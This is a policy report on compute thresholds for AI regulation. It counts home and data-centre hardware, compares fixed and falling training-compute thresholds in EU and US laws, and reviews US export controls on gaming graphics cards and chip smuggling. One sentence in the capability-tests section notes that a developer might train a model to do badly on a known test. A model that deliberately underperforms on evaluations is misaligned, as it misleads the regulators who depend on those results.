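In July, about 36% of machines in Steam's survey reported 16 gigabytes of graphics memory or more. After subtracting those with exactly 16 or 24 gigabytes, about 4.7% remain, equal to 9 million machines. Less than a tenth of them have an RTX 5090. The share with 64 gigabytes rose by half a percentage point that month, according to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs*, but no gaming card has that much. Most of these machines are probably computers whose main processor and graphics processor share one large pool of memory, unless Steam misread them.

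Macs share memory in the same way, but they make up only about 2% of the Steam survey, and Apple stopped publishing unit sales in 2018. If Apple sells 20 million Macs a year, people keep them for four years, and 10% to 25% have at least 32 gigabytes of memory, then 8 to 20 million such Macs are in use. This estimate, plus up to 8 million machines from the Steam survey, gives the range in the census.

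The estimate for phones is cruder. Manufacturers sell more than a billion smartphones a year. If half of those sold in the past three years can run a compressed model of a little over 2 gigabytes alongside their other software, that is about 1.5 billion phones.

A threshold low enough to cover small models would also reach ordinary office computers. Peddie reported in *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter* that manufacturers shipped 65 million PC processors in the third quarter of 2025. He expected only a quarter of PCs to have a separate graphics processor over the following five years.

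### How the count grows as the threshold falls

The next table lowers a speed threshold tenfold at a time. A site can be a data centre, an office or a home.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Sites at or above it | Increase | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | | Large data centres |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.5× | Medium-sized data centres |
| 100 | 5,000 | 4.5× | Server rooms |
| 10 | 44,000 | 9× | Small clusters |
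| 1 | 435,000 | 10× | Single data-centre chips |
| 0.1 | 7 million or more | 17× | The fastest gaming PCs |
| 0.01 | About 150 million | 20× | Most other gaming PCs |
| 0.001 | Over 1.5 billion | 10× | Phones and ordinary PCs |

As the threshold falls, the count rises slowly at first, then about tenfold with each step, and fastest once the rule covers home computers. The figures down to one H100-equivalent are calculated from assumed size bands, so their steady growth partly reflects those assumptions. The jump at 0.1 is better supported because it relies on data for individual cards in the Steam survey. By their makers' specifications, the RTX 5090, RTX 5080 and RX 9070 XT all exceed a tenth of an H100's 16-bit speed, and together they add almost 7 million machines. The row for 0.01 roughly estimates the number of machines above that speed by counting Steam machines with at least 8 gigabytes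 of graphics memory.

Each reduction in the threshold, down to a tenth of an H100, brings little extra computing power under the rule. Lowering it from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 16 would raise the share of AI-chip capacity covered from 90% to 97%, but would multiply the number of sites by almost 40. Lowering it from one H100-equivalent to a tenth would add computing power equal to about 3% of the AI-chip stock, and 17 times as many sites would be covered.

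Data centres already contain about 20 million AI chips, so adding 7 million gaming cards would raise the number of devices by only about a third. The number of owners would grow far more, because nearly every gaming card has a different owner, while a single company can own a million AI chips.

### Speed thresholds and memory thresholds

For gaming cards, the memory limit in MIRI's treaty (1,280 gigabytes) is stricter than its speed limit. Forty RTX 5090s reach the memory limit, while 76 are needed to exceed the speed limit. Ten desktop computers with 128 gigabytes each would also reach the memory limit, even if they were much too slow for a large training run.

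The number of single machines covered changes less evenly with a memory threshold than with a speed threshold. Manufacturers sell cards in standard memory sizes, so lowering a threshold from 23 to 17 gigabytes would cover few extra machines, while lowering it from 17 to 16 would add between 9 and 34 million. Including 12-gigabyte cards would add another 25 to 41 million. Card speeds are spread more evenly, so a regulator could use a speed threshold to adjust the number of machines covered in smaller steps.

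A memory threshold would identify machines able to run large models, which a speed threshold might miss. But it would have to specify which memory counts. Yuan and colleagues' software can keep a model in the computer's ordinary memory while a small graphics card trains it. In November, 37.38% of Steam machines, or 74 million, had 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory. A rule that counted this memory would cover them regardless of their graphics card.

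### The memory shortage and second-hand machines

A worldwide shortage of memory chips has made graphics cards more expensive in 2026, especially those with more than 8 gigabytes of memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX 5060 And RTX 5070 See A Sudden Jump In Popularity* reports that Nvidia gave priority to 8-gigabyte cards. Even the 12-gigabyte RTX 5070 was selling in October for far above its list price of $550, according to Murtaza.

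So far the shortage seems to have affected which cards people buy more than how many. Manufacturers shipped 12.5 million desktop cards in the second quarter of 2026, 10% more than in the first (Peddie, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). Shipments of desktop processors fell to 14 million in the same quarter, from 21 million two quarters earlier (GfxSpeak, *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report*), though some of the fall may be seasonal. If the shortage continues, it will slow the growth of the high-memory tiers and probably keep older cards in use longer.

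Forecasts of how many graphics cards will be in use differ even when they come from the same analyst. *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) forecast 152 million desktop cards by the end of 2029. Less than a year later, Peddie forecast 193 million for 2030. At 47 million shipments a year, these totals imply that a card stays in use for only three or four years. Yet the RTX 3060, which Nvidia released in 2021, was still the second most common graphics card on Steam in November 2026.

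Many cards are resold, which leaves the number of devices unchanged but makes any register of owners less accurate. If owners resold a tenth of registered cards each year without reporting it, only about two-thirds of the entries would still be correct after four years. No public register of gaming-card owners exists today, so a government would have to start with cards that have already had several owners.

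Used data-centre chips could have a larger effect on the number of sites. Epoch AI believes that many AI chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. If owners eventually sold a tenth of the chips in Air Street's tally one at a time, the buyers could create 46,000 new sites, more than the estimated number of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips add to the problem because they may never have had proper sales records.

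### The most useful missing data

For a treaty like MIRI's, the most useful missing figure is the number of clusters between 16 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. Chipmakers and server companies could supply much of the data needed by reporting how many chips they sell to each customer. Cloud companies and data-centre landlords would have to report where those chips are, because one customer may spread its chips over several sites.

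For home hardware, Nvidia, AMD and Apple could report shipments by model and memory size, which would show how many RTX 5060 Ti cards have 16 gigabytes and how many Macs have 32 or more. In *Valve's latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack*, Club386 asks Valve to publish each sample's size and regional breakdown, which would help analysts correct for surges in Chinese participation. If Valve also separated dedicated graphics memory from shared memory, the estimated range of 9 to 34 million gaming PCs with 16-gigabyte cards would narrow considerably.

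Even complete sales records would not show which machines still work. A survey could ask a random sample of households which computers they own, where they bought them and what became of the old ones. It would cover people who don't use Steam and provide the first good estimate of how quickly a register of owners would go out of date.

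## Fixed thresholds and thresholds lowered over time

A threshold meant to keep a particular capability out of people's homes has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and each reduction means more machines are powerful enough to break the rule. The laws now in force instead set a fixed threshold and require developers to report on or test models that exceed it, but none of them bans training.

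### The laws and their duties

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Duties above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report critical safety incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Signed in December 2025 |
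| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that developers can usually tell in advance, because large training runs take a lot of planning.

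These rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

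California's law counts later fine-tuning by the developer towards a model's training compute. Developers whose models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a proposal that goes further, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would have required developers to register smaller models and obtain a permit before training or releasing larger ones.

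### What a threshold is for

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use a compute threshold to identify models that might be dangerous and to require companies to investigate the risks. The threshold alone should not determine which safety measures a company must take. A regulator might require precautions as soon as a model exceeds the threshold, but should lift them if tests show that the model is safe.

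This works only if compute is a reasonable guide to danger and few developers can cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler doubt that specialised biological models meet either condition. Data quality matters more for these models, and they take so little compute that a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers.

For general-purpose models, the threshold depends on what the regulator wants to learn. A threshold above the largest existing models gives warning of new capabilities, while one at their level lets the regulator check what companies say about current models. A lower threshold adds a margin of safety but will cover many harmless models. In 2024 the American order took the first approach and the EU the second.

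Regulators have less chance to correct a badly placed threshold under a ban, because they learn much less about whether it was right when nobody trains models above it.

### How a fixed number drifts

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer would go from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP in about a year and a half. In July 2024 only one model available in the EU had officially passed 10²⁵, though Heim and Koessler listed three others that probably had and thought there might be a handful more. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass it.

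Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute. The table shows when a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could be trained on one home machine. It applies the range of measured efficiency gains and assumes that hardware does not improve beyond the RTX 5090 gaming card.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years | Years until one card could do the training in a year |
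|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 17.5 |
| 2× | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 11.9 |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 7.5 |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 3.6 |
| 20× | 5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 2.7 |

At any of these rates, a developer could soon build an equivalent model without crossing the threshold. Models just below the threshold also improve. At 3× a year, a model trained three years from now with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP would match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, well above California's threshold.

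A fixed threshold can therefore become both too strict and too lenient, because it covers more developers but misses new models as capable as those it was written for. A threshold has to fall as fast as training becomes more efficient to keep covering the same capability, but it has to rise as fast as the largest models' training compute to keep covering only those models. If both started at 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that fell by a factor of 3 each year and one that rose by a factor of 4.5 each year would differ by a factor of about 2,500 after three years.

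| Design | Threshold after three years (FLOP) | Effect on the number of regulated parties |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10²⁵ | Grows as developers spend more |
| Lowered threefold a year | 3.7 × 10²³ | Grows much faster |
| Tied to the largest models | 9 × 10²⁶ | Stays roughly level |
| Revised by an agency | Depends on its aims | Can match the agency's capacity |
| Fixed number plus capability tests | 10²⁵ | As many developers tested, fewer under the strictest duties |
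| Fixed number, also counting run-time compute | 10²⁵ | Adds companies that run models, and possibly their users |

### Lowering the number on a schedule

Of these designs, only a ratcheting threshold keeps a ban covering the same capability, and it also changes who could break the ban. The next table shows how many H100-equivalents, running at 40% of full speed, are needed to reach each threshold within a year, and roughly how many sites have that much hardware today. The last three columns show when a threshold that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP would reach each level.

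| Threshold (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | Sites able to exceed it | Years at 2× | Years at 3× | Years at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 6,000 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 10²³ | 8 | 55,000 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 10²² | 0.8 | Over 435,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 3 |
| 10²¹ | 0.08 | Over 7 million | 13.3 | 8.4 | 4 |

These counts are rough and leave out growth in hardware over the same years. Most owners would never attempt such a run, so a reporting law would affect far fewer of them, but an authority enforcing a ban would have to consider everyone who could break it.

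Lawmakers who set a schedule also have to assume a rate of progress. If a law lowered the threshold threefold a year but the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell tenfold, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. If the compute needed only halved each year, the threshold would be more than three times too low by then, and the law would ban models that lacked the capability.

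One alternative is to define the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP "at 2023 efficiency", and regulators would calculate the current equivalent. By 2026 that would be 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP if algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, but 10²² if it improved 10× a year, so people who disagreed about the rate of progress would also disagree about whether a developer had broken the law. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using this measure. Researchers have not agreed which test of performance to base it on, and a developer would know the result only after training.

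A lowered threshold would also cover old models that nobody considers dangerous, because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 is much weaker than one trained with the same amount in 2026. A law could avoid this by applying each year's threshold only to models trained from that year on.

The threshold does not have to fall faster than efficiency improves. A capability can become less dangerous as defences improve, and Heim and Koessler point out that the threshold might then fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise. This applies to software flaws that defenders can repair, but not to an AI system that nobody can control.

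### Following the largest models

A law could instead set its threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest known model. In 2025 that model was Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-5 would have been just above it and Kimi K2.5 far below.

This rule keeps the number of regulated developers small and needs no estimate of algorithmic progress. It suits a policy like that of Pilz and colleagues, who want governments to watch the leading developers. But if the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, today's largest model would drop out of the regulated group after about 18 months, despite being no safer. The threshold would rise over time, whereas a ban on a particular capability needs it to fall.

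*Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study with the same title as Heim and Koessler's paper, warns that leading developers might manipulate the threshold by choosing what to disclose. Smaller developers would also find it harder to plan, since another company's training run could change their legal duties.

### Letting an agency revise the number

The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. The AI Act requires it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block but not amend. The Act cites "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for a change.

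Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if it is meant to cover a fixed capability, but cheaper hardware lets more developers reach the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the regulator is short of staff. Heim and Koessler think the threshold in the EU AI Act is probably meant to follow the largest models, because the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

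The 2025 study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla reaches a similar conclusion. They wrote it as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would lower it only as a last resort, and would use other rules to deal with capabilities that spread to smaller developers.

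Their main reason is the regulator's capacity. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 were extremely uncertain, with ranges extending from 25 to 2,007. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, as Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is nearly two people per model if the law covers 20 models, but one for every five or six if it covers 200.

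Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission included a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)), but by April it had not committed to a change. In September Ansari still listed 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold in force.

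The American order gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to revise its thresholds. In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

An agency can respond to evidence that no schedule could anticipate, such as a sudden advance in algorithms or a new defence. But its budget and lobbying by companies will also influence its choices. So far, the pressure in the EU has been to raise the threshold, but banning a fixed capability would require an agency willing to keep lowering it.

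### Adding capability tests

A regulator could also use compute to decide which models to test, and let the results determine the developer's further duties. The EU AI Act partly does this. A developer can argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An error in the threshold therefore matters less than it would under a law that relied on compute alone.

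The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the Act's reliance on single numbers as a departure from technology-neutral law. Capability tests answer part of that objection, but it is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a known test. A ban on training would still need a measure that can be applied before the model exists.

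Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes counting a model's users as well (CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*). This would cover popular models that took little compute to train, but not a dangerous model that one person had trained at home.

### Counting fine-tuning and run-time compute

A developer can stay below a training threshold by starting from someone else's model. To address this, the AI Office proposed that anyone who used more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model take on the duties for models with systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The AI Office believed that no existing modification was that large. An RTX 5090 would need almost 1,300 years to perform that much computation, so the rule would not affect fine-tuning at home.

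Heim and Koessler would exclude fine-tuning from the compute count because it usually adds little to the total and many different people may fine-tune the same model. A threshold low enough to include fine-tuners would cover many hobbyists and small companies.

Distillation raises a similar question. The preamble to the AI Act says that the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude it, partly because inspectors would struggle to tell which model had produced the data. But when a developer trains a model directly on a stronger model's outputs, Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run the stronger model, though not the compute used to train it. If the law also counted the stronger model's training compute, a small distilled model could count as exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers could no longer use distillation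 to avoid the threshold. However, a regulator could apply that rule only to developers who admitted which model they had copied.

Extending these thresholds to run-time compute would cover models that reason at length, but the limit would have to be extremely low to affect home use. An RTX 5090 running all day at 40% of full speed performs about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the EU's training threshold. A rule that covered this would apply to almost anyone who used AI heavily on a gaming PC.

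### The case for leaving the number alone

A fixed threshold lets developers know the rules before they spend money. Training runs often take two to six months, and Erben and colleagues want regulators to announce likely changes in advance so that a threshold does not change during a run. A fixed threshold also requires no forecasts and gives companies and governments fewer revisions to lobby over. The choice of counting method makes only a modest difference, because the two usual ways of estimating training compute rarely differ by more than a factor of two.

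For people worried about state power, a fixed number also stops an agency from gradually extending its authority to home computers without a vote. If gaming cards keep improving by 1.28× a year, it will be more than 30 years before one card can reach a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by running for a year.

But home users stay below the threshold only because it doesn't account for better algorithms. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, then in less than eight years one of today's cards could train a model equivalent to a current 10²⁵ FLOP model, and the law would not apply. That may be acceptable for a reporting law, because regulators would already have studied similar models from large developers. A ban would fail, though, unless governments also stopped algorithms from improving, as MIRI's treaty is meant to do.

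A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting an agency lower the threshold only as far as a fixed floor. With a floor of 10²³ FLOP, someone would need to run about eight H100s for a year to break the rule, so it would affect almost no home users. A threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year would reach the floor in a little over four years. Extending the ban to smaller machines would then require a vote by the legislature.

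## Export controls on gaming graphics cards and the choice of performance measure

The United States has restricted exports of fast computers for decades. Mass-market products have reached the limits twice, first with ordinary PCs in the 1990s and then with Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card in 2023. Both episodes show how hard it is for a government to control a computing product that millions of people buy.

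### Limits on PCs in the 1990s

In the 1990s, American export rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, a company needed a licence to sell a machine above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in any of about 50 countries, including China and Russia. The limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS. Congress soon required officials to check every machine above 2,000 MTOPS after it was delivered to one of these countries. By 2000, the fastest home PCs had reached 2,000 MTOPS. Apple had already advertised its Power Mac G4 as a computer the government classed as a weapon.

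The government kept raising the limit for civilian buyers, to 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002, which was 27 times the 1996 limit. A 10,000-MTOPS machine was as useful for designing weapons in 2002 as it had been in 1996, but such machines had become too common to control.

In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives more weight to the vector processors found in many supercomputers than to ordinary ones. The limit rose from 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second in 2006 to 29 trillion by 2018. Intel and AMD (2026) still publish APP figures for their processors, and the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026, require one in licence applications for computers. But AI chips mostly calculate with numbers of 16 bits or fewer,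 which APP ignores, so regulators needed another measure for them.

### How to calculate TPP and performance density

That measure is Total Processing Performance (TPP). A US tariff notice republished by the customs broker Gomsa (2026) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip could theoretically perform each second. Each step counts as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The bit length is the size of the numbers. A chip usually works faster on numbers with fewer bits, so the rules use whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. The rules exclude the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

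By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 4090 can perform 330.3 trillion of these steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

2 × 330.3 × 8 ≈ 5,285

The card performs half as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 8 bits, and its TPP is the same. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The RTX 4090's processor covers about 609 square millimetres, so its density is 8.7. National Law Review explains that regulators added this measure to stop buyers from combining many smaller data-centre chips. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of just under 4,000 but still have a density of about 19.

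### Why the 2023 rules caught the RTX 4090

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that were fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. The RTX 4090, which went on sale that month, was fast enough to be covered but had no high-speed connection to other chips. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China, along with versions of its data-centre chips that had slower connections.

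A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it was dropping the connection test. The new rules require a licence to export a data-centre chip to China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that this exempted some high-end gaming chips, but the RTX 4090's TPP was 10% over the limit.

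Even then, the card could qualify for an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the exception as covering non-data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The exporter notifies BIS, and the government decides within 25 days whether the sale may go ahead or needs a licence.

Nvidia also designed slower cards for China that needed neither a licence nor a notification.

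| Card | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 8 | 5,285 |
| RTX 4090D, for China | 588 | 8 | 4,707 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 |
| RTX 5090D, for China | 1,188 | 4 | 4,750 |

Both Chinese versions are within 2% of the limit. For the RTX 4090D, Nvidia switched off about a ninth of the processor's cores. Nine of these cards have slightly more computing power than eight RTX 4090s, so the rule had little effect on anyone who could afford an extra card. For the RTX 5090D, Nvidia left the cores unchanged and slowed only the AI calculations, which cut the TPP by 29% but had little effect on gaming performance.

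The limit will affect more products if it stays where it is. The RTX 5080, the next card down in Nvidia's range, has a TPP of about 3,600. If TPP in that tier grows by 1.28× a year, as it has for Nvidia's top gaming card, a successor released two years later would reach about 5,900, above the limit. The government would then have to raise the limit, as it did in the 1990s, or control a much more common card.

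Some general-purpose processors have started to exceed the limit too. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need a notification for export to China. Three processors from Tachyum might need a full licence. CSET believes BIS probably never intended to control general-purpose processors, which crossed the limit because designers were adding circuits for AI. It expects American companies to respond by disabling those circuits in versions for China.

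### Memory as a second measure

TPP does not measure how fast a chip can read its memory. The 2023 rules required notification for most data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if their density was at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20, a data-centre chip for China, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just below both limits. But it could read its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than an H100, which made it well suited to running language models.

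The United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, using memory bandwidth as one of the criteria. That August, Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090D gaming card with a version that had the same calculating speed but a quarter less memory bandwidth and 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32.

BIS wrote a bandwidth limit into its published rules in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change took effect on 15 January and relaxed the controls. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for China, but it now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, the H100's successor, qualifies. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and may ship no more than half as many units to China and Macau as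 to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, so the government doesn't have to rely on the maker's specifications.

The tariff notice uses the same two measures much more narrowly. One of its categories covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. These ranges fit almost no product except AMD's MI325X. Such a narrow definition leaves nearly all other products unaffected, but a small design change would take a chip outside it.

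### From selling chips to renting them

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 rule, extended the licence requirement to many other countries through which chips might reach China, and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement applies to these subsidiaries.

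BIS extended the controls to rented computing on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The duty also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media. It also requires a licence to export chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

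According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s, which would deliver about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at 40% of full speed, just under the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. The rule therefore uses a measure designed for single chips to limit clusters, although at a level far above anything in a home.

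Congress may tighten the controls further. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) mentions a bill pending in the Senate. The Washington Sun reported in December 2026 that lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

### Could gaming cards replace data-centre chips?

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examines how much AI computing power China could gain by stockpiling gaming cards. It simulates three scenarios up to 2035.

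| Scenario | How Chinese buyers get the cards | IAPS's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough to avoid stricter controls | Likely if limits on Chinese chipmaking work and policy on gaming cards stays much the same |
| Massive investment | Legal imports on a very large scale | Implausible, because the United States would react; an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, plus smuggling | Better policy and enforcement could cut the total to about a third |

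IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards in ten years. They would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to match the training compute IAPS expected GPT-5 to need. But they would not be enough for China to keep up with the leading developers, and would probably add no more than a fifth of the computing power China would get from its own AI chips.

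High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips, and IAPS estimated that they offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. Later prices support this estimate, with an RTX 5090 at $2,500 offering about five times as much TPP per dollar as an H100 at $31,000. The advantage is only about 2.6-fold for 16-bit speed, which is more relevant to training. TPP favours the gaming card because it gives full credit for 4-bit calculations.

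IAPS expected data-centre chips to be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and five times as fast by 2035. Measured by TPP, the gap has grown sooner than forecast. The H100 has three times the TPP of the RTX 4090, while the B200, a newer Nvidia data-centre chip, has 5.4 times that of the RTX 5090. TPP is only a rough guide to training speed. It leaves out the faster memory and connections of data-centre chips, so the real gap may be wider.

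There is no public sign that anyone has trained a leading Chinese model on a stockpile of gaming cards. IAPS had said buyers would have less reason to build such a stockpile if they could smuggle data-centre chips or rent them abroad, and Chinese companies did both. The January 2026 rule may weaken the incentive further, since a company with a licence can import H200s. But the forecasts run to 2035, and a stockpile could still become attractive if companies lost access to these other sources.

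IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because it knew of no technical definition that chip designers could not get around. It suggested refusing the exception for any future gaming card highly suited to large AI workloads. It also suggested that makers void the warranties of gaming cards used in data centres. Nvidia's software licence already forbids that use.

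This distinction lets gamers buy cards freely because the American government is worried about large clusters in China. A ban on home training could not use the same distinction, because it would have to cover the cards that the distinction exempts.

### Smuggled chips and converted cards

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling, putting the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist had given only a 50% chance that the 2024 figure would exceed 12,500.

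The new estimate is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from press investigations and known cases. Grunewald and Fist's search of three Chinese online marketplaces gives it some independent support. They found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they consider these data unreliable. Smuggled chips reportedly cost little more than legal ones in the United States, which suggests that sellers did not expect to be caught often.

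The median estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 is about 4% of the 3.3 million that Nvidia's revenue that year would have bought. But smuggled chips may have made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 (range 1% to 40%). So the controls probably made computing power scarcer in China, but did not stop determined buyers from getting it.

BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia to prevent this. Grunewald and Fist calculate that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were probably more than twice BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls. They recommend more funding, rewards for whistleblowers and software that lets a chip's owner prove where the chip is.

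IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops have converted gaming cards for AI work by adding memory or changing their shape to fit servers, and that resellers were stockpiling the cards. A rule based on how much memory a card has when it leaves the factory would miss these conversions. Speed and memory bandwidth are harder to increase later because they depend mostly on the processor.

### Why a border is easier to control than a home

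Export controls apply when a company sells or ships a chip. IAPS notes that a handful of American firms dominate the market for gaming cards. Those firms publish specifications, keep sales records and have a lot to lose by breaking the rules. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater. The worst offenders can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS expected its January 2026 change to add only about 100 licence applications a year. By contrast, about 800,000 people already own an RTX 5090, and they need no permission to use it.

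The controls also apply after a chip is sold. Greenberg Traurig warns that data centres can be liable for restricted chips that belong to their tenants, but a gaming card used at home has no data centre to hold liable.

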